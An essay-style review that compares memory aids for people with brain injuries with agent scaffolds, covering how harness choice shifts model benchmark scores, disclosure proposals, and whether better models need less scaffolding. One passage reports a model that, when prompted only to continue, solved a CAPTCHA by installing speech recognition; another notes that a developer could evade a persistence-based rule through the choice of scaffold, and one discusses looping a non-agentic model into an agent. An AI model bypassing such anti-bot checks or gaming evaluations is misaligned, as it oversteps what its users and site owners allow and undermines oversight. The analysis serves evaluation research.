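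There seems to be no published economic evaluation of NeuroPage. *Neuropsychological rehabilitation interventions for people with an acquired brain injury*, a plan for a systematic review of economic evaluations in this field, cites a projected cost of €33 billion for traumatic brain injury in Europe. That figure indicates the problem's size but doesn't show whether any particular aid is worth its price.

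The cost of a pager is better measured per additional completed task than per success, since people can't usually retry a missed appointment. In the trial, people with traumatic brain injuries completed about 25 more of every 100 tasks with the pager. If the service cost £10 a week (an invented price) and sent 40 reminders in that time, it would produce about ten extra completed tasks at about £1 each. A full evaluation would also count time saved by relatives, such as R.P.'s husband, who no longer had to prompt her to take her medication.

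A notebook costs almost nothing to buy, but learning to use it can take a long time. *Memory rehabilitation* reports that the 19-year-old whom Sohlberg and Mateer taught needed six months of intensive training. With a pager, other people do more of the work. When those people are relatives, their hours may not be counted, which makes the aid look cheaper than it is.

### Costs of relying on reminders

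People without brain injuries also have to decide which intentions to remember and which to leave to a reminder. Psychologists call leaving them to a reminder *intention offloading*. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of this research, describes a computer task by Gilbert and colleagues in which people forgot about 45% of the time when they relied on their own memory and about 5% of the time when they used reminders.

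When using reminders has a downside, though, people tend to use them more than they should, partly because they underestimate their own memory. But Gilbert and colleagues found that people still used too many reminders after easy practice and praise had made them overconfident. Sachdeva and Gilbert reduced this overuse by paying people for good performance, which suggests that people also use reminders to avoid mental effort. Habit plays a part too. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, people who had been required to use reminders tended to keep using them when they had a choice.

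Each reminder takes only a little time to set, but *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* points out that the total time could become unacceptable if people set one for every routine activity. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, people performed almost perfectly when reminders were easy to set, but less well when setting them took more physical effort. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* reports that drawing people's attention to the drawbacks of reminders led them to rely on reminders less and come closer to the best mix of reminders and memory.

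A more serious worry is that reminders weaken memory. Scarampi and Gilbert found that reminders had no short-term effect on later unaided memory, and *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* calls fears of long-term harm overstated, but short experiments can't settle whether reminders cause such harm. Reminders may also make people overconfident. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, people who had a reminder to send an email were more confident that they would send it on time, but it is unclear whether their confidence matched their performance.

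These drawbacks are probably minor for someone with dense amnesia, who has little unaided memory to weaken. Using too few reminders is a greater danger. When Scarampi and Gilbert let people set reminders, adults aged 65 to 84 set only slightly more than younger adults and still did worse on the task. The older adults also overestimated how well they could do without reminders. People with failing memories may therefore need someone else to notice that they need help, which takes more of other people's time.

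### Wrong and out-of-date entries

Trust in an aid makes its errors more dangerous. If a doctor halves a dose and nobody updates the alarm, a patient who has forgotten the appointment will take the old dose when it sounds. Agents have the same problem with outdated notes. Wu and colleagues' memory agent can delete them, but only if it detects that they are out of date.

The cost per success can also include harm. If each run has a probability $q$ of causing damage that costs $h$, the expected cost of a success is $(c+qh)/p$. In the earlier example, a run with reminders cost 1.10 dollars and a success cost 2.40 dollars. A 1% chance of causing 100 dollars of damage in each run would raise the cost of a success to about 4.58 dollars. The price of the tokens may therefore matter less than whether someone keeps the notes accurate, especially if the agent can delete a customer's data.

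### Paying for judgement

Sending R.P. the words "bath time" cost very little. The value lay in knowing that she needed a message, what it should be and when it should arrive. Opus 4.6 supplied that judgement for Wu and colleagues' reminders, so a company could instead give Opus 4.6 the whole job. On the command-line tasks, Sonnet 4.5 with reminders had a slightly higher pass rate than Opus 4.6 alone, so its cost per success is lower only if a run with reminders costs less than about 1.05 times as much as a run of Opus alone. On the customer-service tasks, where Opus alone did better, a run with reminders would have to cost at least 7% less than a run of Opus alone.

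The daughter of the woman with the passport has a similar choice, since she might renew it herself in less time than it takes to plan the errand for her mother. But her mother may want to do it herself, which would be a reason to spend the extra hour. A company that wants a website has no such reason to prefer that the weaker model do the work.

When people can reuse a judgement, each use takes less work. An engineer can write "read the progress file" once, and the same instruction will serve every project that has such a file. If designing a scaffold costs $F$ and it serves $N$ runs, design adds $F/N$ to the cost of each run. A scaffold that cost 50,000 dollars to design adds 5 cents per run over a million runs, but 500 dollars per run over a hundred. The daughter's plan for the passport takes a lot of work per use because it serves one errand. A daily medication reminder takes much less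 per use, as long as the prescription stays the same.

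## Whether persistence can be credited to the model apart from its scaffold

Leaderboards usually list an agent's score under the name of its model. If an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 completes 78% of a set of tasks, readers tend to treat 78% as a fact about Opus 4.5, although the score also depends on the scaffold. How much of the score can be credited to the model depends on how it performs in other scaffolds, which researchers can measure by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks.

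These experiments measure task success, which depends on more than persistence. An agent can fail because it stops too early or loses track of its goal, but also because it lacks the necessary knowledge or a tool for opening a file. A scaffold could therefore double the success rate without making the agent more persistent.

### Splitting a score into parts

Let $y_{mh}$ be the average score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$. It splits into four parts:

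$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all the model-scaffold pairs tested. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_h$ is the scaffold's average minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{mh}$ is how much better or worse the pair does than $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$.

Suppose two models get the following (invented) scores:

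| | Plain scaffold | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The average score is 55%. Model A adds 10 points and model B subtracts 10, while the planning scaffold adds 5 and the plain one subtracts 5. These effects reproduce every score exactly (model A with the plain scaffold scores 55 + 10 − 5 = 60%), so the interaction is zero. Model A leads by 20 points with either scaffold, so an evaluator can report that lead without naming a scaffold.

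Now suppose the scores come out like this instead:

| | Plain scaffold | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 55% |

The overall average and the scaffold effects haven't changed, but both model effects are now zero and every interaction is plus or minus 10 points. Model A is better in the plain scaffold and model B in the planning one. Averaging over scaffolds doesn't show which model is better, because the average depends on which scaffolds the evaluator tried. If the evaluator added another plain scaffold that gave the same scores as the existing one, model A would average 56.7% and model B 50%, although neither model had changed. The same addition to the earlier table would leave model A's lead at 20 points. Only the earlier table therefore justifies assigning each model a level of its own, and even that level is relative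 to the tasks and scaffolds tested.

Results often fall in between. A model may lead by 5 points in one scaffold and 30 in another, so the ranking holds but the size of the lead changes. Some interactions like this come from measuring success in percentages. Going from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as going from 90% to about 95%, so a scaffold could improve two models' odds equally while adding 20 points to one score and about 5 to the other. Changing the scale can't remove a reversed ranking, because any sensible scale keeps higher scores above lower ones.

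### Large differences between scaffolds

CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, produced something close to the reversed table. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the test's creators normally used. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. The creators then checked the Claude Code answers by hand and corrected grading errors, which raised the score to 95%. They didn't check the CORE-Agent answers by hand, so the fair comparison is still between 42% and 78%.

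The older Opus 4.1 went the other way:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Here the model and scaffold effects are each 6.7 points in size, and the interactions are 11.1 points. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each score, and the percentages correspond to 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 therefore solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which could easily be chance, while Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, which almost certainly isn't. The benchmark's creators offer two untested explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back a stronger one.

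Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more systematic comparison and registered his predictions beforehand. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require things like searching the web and reading files. Starace gave 53 easier and 86 harder questions to five models, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
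- *Planner-Actor-Rater*, in which the same model plays three roles, dividing up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress.
- *Planner-then-executor*, in which the model writes a complete plan and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. These scores leave out runs that hit a software fault on Anthropic's side. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The faults occurred when agents fetched web pages, and the affected questions may have been harder than average, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

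The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. For Opus 4.7, the two scaffolds with identical tools had nearly the same estimated effect, so the tools could explain much of the gap between ReAct and the other two, but they can't explain all the differences in the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the harder questions with Planner-then-executor, at 86% compared with 75% for Planner-Actor-Rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest on the easier questions with Planner-then-executor, at 23%, about half its score with its best scaffold. In a statistical test, scaffold effects differed between models by far more than would be expected by chance.

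A recent example involving memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for one model in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of long conversations.

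GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning settings. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. On games it solved in both scaffolds, it used about half as many tokens in the Provider Adapter.

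Much like the woman with the passport, the agent in the Standard scaffold must decide what to write down before it forgets. The weights are identical in both conditions, so the 36 or 37 extra points aren't due to a better model. They may not be due to greater persistence either. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning might keep trying just as steadily but have to work out the rules again, and the score depends on how efficiently it plays as well as how far it gets.

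### A comparison that found no difference

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. METR runs most of its tests in ReAct or Triframe. Triframe is its own scaffold, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Critics suspected that tests in these general-purpose scaffolds understated what models could do in commercial ones.

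In February 2026, METR published a test of this with two models. It compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold. It then resampled the results at random many times to see how easily chance could change them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Codex did worse, if anything, but neither difference was statistically significant.

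METR also checked for flaws that might have hidden a benefit by regrading correct answers that the scoring had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and in preliminary results the time horizon barely changed. The comparison is still incomplete because METR tested the ordinary GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had trained for Codex.

### Why the results differ

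On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but on METR's tasks Claude Code brought it no gain. Much of this difference probably comes from the scaffolds used for comparison, since a large gap can mean that one scaffold is excellent or that the other is poor. CORE-Agent was built when the best agents solved about 20% of CORE-Bench, and it may have suited Opus 4.5 badly. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each model was already in the better of METR's two scaffolds.

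The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to keep using what it discovered many moves ago, so a scaffold that discards the agent's reasoning is a serious handicap. The bug fixes that Liu and Han tested mostly fitted in one context window, and switching scaffolds changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same one.

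Noise exaggerates some of the gaps. Even three identical scaffolds would get slightly different scores. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps in the GAIA experiment were 4 and 6 points, so it may have performed about equally well in all three scaffolds. The 28-point gap is also the largest of ten, and people hear about the largest more often than the typical one. This doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, but it suggests that most changes of scaffold matter less than the famous examples.

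### How much belongs to each

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five openly available models and five scaffolds three times on each of 107 medical tasks, for 8,025 runs in all. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

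The model therefore matters most, but how much the scaffold contributes depends on the task. On questions about patient histories too long for the context window, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. On long data-processing jobs, which agents rarely completed, repeated runs of the same model and scaffold differed about as much as different models did. No scaffold was consistently best, and a model's best scaffold was clearly ahead of its second-best in only 2 of 20 comparisons.

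Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report nearly the opposite. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 software bugs, and the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they chose models with almost equal published scores and scaffolds that ranged from deliberately minimal to fully equipped, which made a large ratio likely. Wang and colleagues used a wider range of models and scaffolds that people actually use. Neither result gives a single share that belongs to the model, because the share depends on which models and scaffolds are tested.

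Zhang and colleagues also report that when they compared pairs of models across pairs of scaffolds, the ranking reversed in six of nine cases. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce about 4.5 reversals. Three of the six depend on gaps of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. They have much better evidence that scaffolds change scores than that scaffolds change rankings.

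Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a more striking reversal with current models. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, two of their four general-purpose scaffolds gave these results:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 63 | 19 of 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 63 | 38 of 63 |

Claude leads the other model by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so they couldn't measure noise directly. If the runs were independent, the standard error of Claude's 8-point lead would be about 9 points, so Claude may not really be ahead in OpenHands. The standard error of the 38-point swing between the scaffolds would be about 12. The evidence that the scaffold changes the gap between the models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which model is ahead, even though this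 swing is the most extreme contrast between the two models on these tasks.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best in a scaffold called openJiuwen on all three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, which covered different kinds of work. For the other four models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, its own company's scaffold.

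### Which part keeps going

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because it stopped early. Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring persistence in an experiment where they removed one component at a time from their own scaffold. Without the current plan in its context on every turn, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, gave up much sooner on jobs such as resolving an insurance denial through several hospital websites. Its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 percentage points, to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did these jobs about equally well with and without the plan.

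Both models needed help to keep going, though of different kinds and on different tasks, so it would be wrong to credit Qwen's persistence to the model itself and GPT-OSS-120B's to its scaffold. On a different set of tasks, clinical calculations, removing the plan nearly doubled the number of runs in which Qwen failed to produce the required file, from 24 to 47 of 96. Qwen also depended on a component that summarised old history. When Wang and colleagues removed it and kept the amount of text per request small, the history overflowed in 67 of Qwen's 72 website runs and its success rate fell by 39 points.

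The ready-made scaffolds in *MedicalHarness* also differed mainly in whether agents finished. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the share of runs that ended with any answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. Finishing is closer to persistence than correctness is, though an agent that persists can still fail to deliver an answer because of a formatting problem.

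Li and colleagues read through matched runs to see whether the model or the scaffold determined the response when something went wrong. In 180 of the 192 cases where an agent received a sign of failure, the model did, usually by diagnosing the problem or trying a specific repair. The scaffold mainly affected whether the agent received a sign at all. In the PI scaffold, Kimi K3 once ran an image-editing command that left the program waiting for input. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the run stalled until the task's 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout after five minutes, and the model then found the cause, checked the image and passed the task.

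Kimi's failure in PI is therefore poor evidence that it lacks persistence, because it never got a chance to try again. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits on commands in PI, which may be one reason it did so well there. Other scaffolds stop a run before the model has finished. OpenHands, for example, does so after repeated identical errors, which happened 55 times, 48 of them with Kimi. openJiuwen instead asks the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This revived 100 runs, 48 of which went on to earn at least some credit.

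Starace's results show that agents can be more active without being more persistent. On the harder GAIA questions, agents in ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, more than twice as many as in the other scaffolds. But after a tool error, they reached a correct answer only 38% of the time, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. METR noticed a case where an aid seemed to make an agent persist with its plan at the expense of its goal. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, discovered at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

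The model deserves some of the credit for persistence, because models given the same feedback differ in how well they use it. But the experiments don't support a single figure for how persistent a model is. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, such as "this model usually repairs a failed command when the scaffold reports the failure". That claim describes the model's tendency to continue when given clear information, and evaluators can test it in several scaffolds.

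### The case for disclosing scaffolds

A score reported without its scaffold can mislead even careful readers. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard scaffold, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard scaffold, Astra's lead was still large, but it was 55 points instead of 92. The change of scaffold therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent progress.

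OpenAI had already complained about the 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing history, the same settings that later helped Astra. With them, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is about five times 7.8%, so the score OpenAI says it tripled must have been higher, perhaps because OpenAI used a different set of games. Claude Opus 5's official score was 30.2%, which is above Sol's 7.8% but below its 38.3%.

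François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but scaffolds built for the benchmark aren't. A scaffold built for a specific task can contain most of the solution. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for reporting results with both the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter.

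Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold, including its tools, step limits, handling of old history, retry and stopping rules, checks on the work and points where a human must approve. To compare models, they would accept either running all the models in one disclosed scaffold or varying both model and scaffold. The first design gives a clean ranking, but only for that scaffold. The second needs at least two models in two scaffolds, which is the smallest experiment that can detect an interaction between model and scaffold.

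One objection is that separating a model from its scaffold is artificial because customers buy them together. Zhang and colleagues agree as far as deployment is concerned, but reply that anyone who ranks *models* is already claiming to have separated them. A common scaffold would be simpler than disclosure, as another objection holds, but the results for Claude and GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and PI show how much could depend on which scaffold the evaluators chose.

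The right scaffold for a test also depends on what the test is for. A customer deciding whether to trust an agent with a website needs its score in the scaffold the customer will use. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could sustain a dangerous project needs to test it in the strongest scaffold someone might plausibly build, and should treat the result as a lower bound. A rule that exempted models below some persistence score would be easy to evade if it didn't specify a scaffold, since a developer could submit the model in a scaffold that ends runs early.

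### Putting a non-agentic model in a loop

The same problem affects proposals to make AI safe by leaving agency out of the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it and would have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it for research and as a guardrail that estimates whether another agent's proposed action would cause harm.

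Suppose an engineer puts such a system in a simple loop. On each turn, the scaffold describes the state of the chat website, prompts the system for the command most likely to lead to a finished site, and runs that command. The system only answers questions, and its weights don't encode a goal of building a website. But if its answers were good, the system and scaffold together would plan, act and recover from errors until the site worked. The designers could not easily prevent this by making the answers worse, because much of a scientific assistant's usefulness comes from predicting the consequences of actions.

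Gwern Branwen made the economic side of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to earlier proposals similar to Scientist AI. He argued that systems that act would outperform systems that only advise, so people would have strong incentives to turn advisers into agents. The rapid spread of scaffolds for language models fits that prediction, though language models were not designed to resist being turned into agents.

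An incident in Li and colleagues' experiments shows how little a loop may need to add to make a model persist. GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and in three different scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to complete it. In two of them, nothing prompted it to continue, and the task failed. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a general instruction to continue working on the task, twice. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra is certainly not a Scientist AI, but it had handed control back to a person, and a standard message was enough to make it carry on.

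The proposal still has some value. A model with no goals of its own wouldn't start the loop and would have no reason to resist being switched off. Used as a guardrail, it would also run in a scaffold that gave it a veto but no project to complete. But "non-agentic" would then describe the model only in the scaffolds its designers intended. Keeping the whole system non-agentic would require controlling who can obtain the model and what software they can put around it.

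## Whether better models need less scaffolding

As models improve, engineers remove parts of the scaffold that made up for things earlier models did badly or couldn't do at all. They also add new parts, because a better model can attempt tasks that used to be out of reach. When a model keeps working at a task without the scaffolding that was once needed to make it do so, its persistence looks more like its own.

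### What Anthropic took out and what it kept

The chat-website scaffold that Anthropic described in November 2025 gave each new session a feature list and a progress file. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up as the conversation neared what it treated as its length limit, whether or not the work was done. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary didn't stop it, so the scaffold emptied the context window and started a new session from handoff notes. These resets worked, but they used extra tokens and time, and the notes had to contain everything the next session needed.

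Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so an Anthropic engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session. But the engineer made the scaffold bigger in other ways. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tested the result in a browser. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

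The engineer compared this scaffold with a plain agent by asking each for a program that makes retro video games. According to *anthropic agent harness design*, yx-yan's blog summary of the work, the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200, while the plain agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The plain agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The engineer could play a game made with the scaffolded agent's program, though a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

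When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer had already tried cutting the scaffold back drastically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time was more informative:

| Part of the scaffold | With Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets with handoff notes | Used | Dropped | Not used |
| Building one feature at a time | Used | Used | Dropped |
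| Separate planner | Not used (the first session wrote the feature list) | Added | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | Not used | Added, checked every sprint | Kept, moved to the end |

Without sprints, the generator still worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The planner and evaluator both stayed. Without the planner, the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator still found serious gaps in the music program, where users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button didn't record. On easier jobs, which Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense.

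These are one developer's observations on a few runs, and the developer was also the main judge of quality. The $200 and $124 bills are for different applications, so the difference between them isn't a measure of savings. Anthropic's account also includes no matching run of Opus 4.5 without sprints, so the better model may have made sprints unnecessary, or sprints may never have helped much.

Anthropic has deliberately kept the record. Its hosted service for long tasks stores the session log outside the scaffold, so a new scaffold can resume from the last event if the old one crashes. Its engineers can't predict what future models will need in their context windows, so they leave the choice of what to include to software they can replace. The service has also become more elaborate in one respect because models improved. Earlier models could manage only one working environment at a time,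 but later ones can decide which of several to send work to.

### Getting more out of the same notes

A better model may also make better use of an aid. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, in a scaffold that let the model summarise its own history and continue. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for this, whereas Opus 4.5 improved with a larger budget and reached 68%. Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same arrangement. The effect of a larger budget on each model is better evidence than the gap in scores, because the newer models would probably have scored higher without summaries too.

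Anthropic also compared the notes that two models kept while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. It had 31 files, including notes on what minor characters said and two near-duplicates about caterpillars. Opus 4.6 had by then won three badges and had ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as that it should throw away surplus items before entering a dungeon because the bag holds only 20.

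The Minecraft experiments by Su and colleagues partly fit this pattern. On the long dragon task, GPT-6 Astra gained about twice as much from the full memory as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the shorter diamond task, it gained less because it needed less help.

### Repairing programs and writing new ones

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in programming. They ran ten models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek, each in both the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode.

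On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank as the Qwen models got stronger, from 6 percentage points with the weakest to 2.67 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex scaffold can fail to help because a model is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it.

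In the Qwen results, an advantage of 6 points is 18 tasks out of 300, and one of 2.67 points is eight. If the runs were independent, each advantage would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the decline could be chance. The drop is larger in results that Hu and colleagues took from a public leaderboard for a related set of bugs, where the scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the odds of success with OpenHands were about 1.8 times those with mini-SWE-agent for the older model and about 1.3 times for the newer one.

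The results were different on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a working program without its code and has to write a new version from scratch. In a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Hu and colleagues then ran the strongest model of each family on all 200:

| Model | OpenCode's advantage on bug fixes | OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench |
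|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

On a third set of 54 open-ended tasks, OpenCode also helped only once models reached a certain strength. This agrees with Starace's finding that the most capable model gained the most from its scaffold on the harder GAIA questions.

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see which helped. A set of specialist helpers raised the two models' scores the most, by 5.9 and 4.5 points. These helpers studied the original program, compared the new version with it and reviewed the work before submission. A to-do list helped only slightly, and shortening the earlier history lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded requirements that the agent needed later.

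The components seem to have corrected how long agents explored. On one task, Qwen3.7-Max in the plain scaffold ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the agent in the plain scaffold looked at the original only three times before writing its version. With the components, it looked 45 times, and its score rose from 62% to 75%. More persistence would have helped on the second task but probably not on the first, where the agent was already persisting with an approach that didn't work.

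Bug fixing may be different because, as Hu and colleagues point out, it follows a fairly fixed routine and usually involves small changes to a few files. Developers have also paid a lot of attention to it, so models may have had specific training that reduces their dependence on a scaffold. Training would then have taken over what the scaffold used to do, but this is a conjecture, since Hu and colleagues didn't observe how the models were trained. They also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons at length might need less help with planning.

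### Models small enough for a home computer

At the other end of the range, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, which fit on an ordinary graphics card. They ran each one in five scaffolds on 18 office-style tasks, such as cleaning up data or writing a report. One scaffold, Mingbird, was their own. A program scored the files that the agent left behind, from 0 to 1:

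| Model size (billions of parameters) | Mingbird | Best rival | Worst rival | Mingbird's lead over the best rival | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Wang and Huang argue that it isn't safe to conclude that scaffolds matter either less or more as models grow. Mingbird's lead over its best rival suggests that they matter less, while the gap between the best and worst scaffolds suggests that they matter more. The worst scaffold at three of the sizes was mini-SWE-agent, which requires replies in a format that the small Qwen models could rarely produce, so its score stayed near zero while the others rose. At the largest size, Mingbird and one rival both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks, which left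 little room for a lead. The 3.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family, so any change there may have nothing to do with size.

Wang and Huang's clearest finding is that one simple rule in Mingbird seems to have mattered much more than the six checks they designed it around. Those checks stop an agent from claiming to be finished when it isn't, but switching all six off made no clear difference to the score at any model size. The simpler rule blocks an action after several identical attempts. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. On eight of the 18 tasks, that model left at least one required file with the rule and none without it, and the reverse never happened. The size of the effect is uncertain because Wang and Huang ran each task only once per version, and average scores at this model size moved by as much as 0.23 when they repeated the same set-up.

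A run in a rival scaffold called pi shows what the rule prevents. The smallest model tried to list a folder's contents, but the command failed because the model had written the folder's name incorrectly. It issued the command 274 times, with only one variation, until its context window was full. In Mingbird, which has a separate tool for listing folders, the same model also got stuck repeating itself on this task. The scaffold blocked the repeated action and cleared most of the context, and the model then wrote the file. Opus 4.5 had made resets unnecessary in Anthropic's scaffold, but a reset helped this much smaller model recover.

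### Training a model to do the scaffold's work

If better models need fewer aids because training has taught them to do what the aids did, it should be possible to teach a model this deliberately. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tried this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a small model in a scaffold, recorded everything the model and scaffold did, and trained a "student" model on the records. They then tested the student on the task without the scaffold.

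A student could fail for two reasons. It might have trouble learning the scaffold's method from examples or applying it to unfamiliar problems, in which case more or better training should help. Or it might lack the *representational capacity* to carry out the whole method, meaning that a network of its size couldn't do so however well it was trained. Then only a bigger network, more written steps or a simpler method would help.

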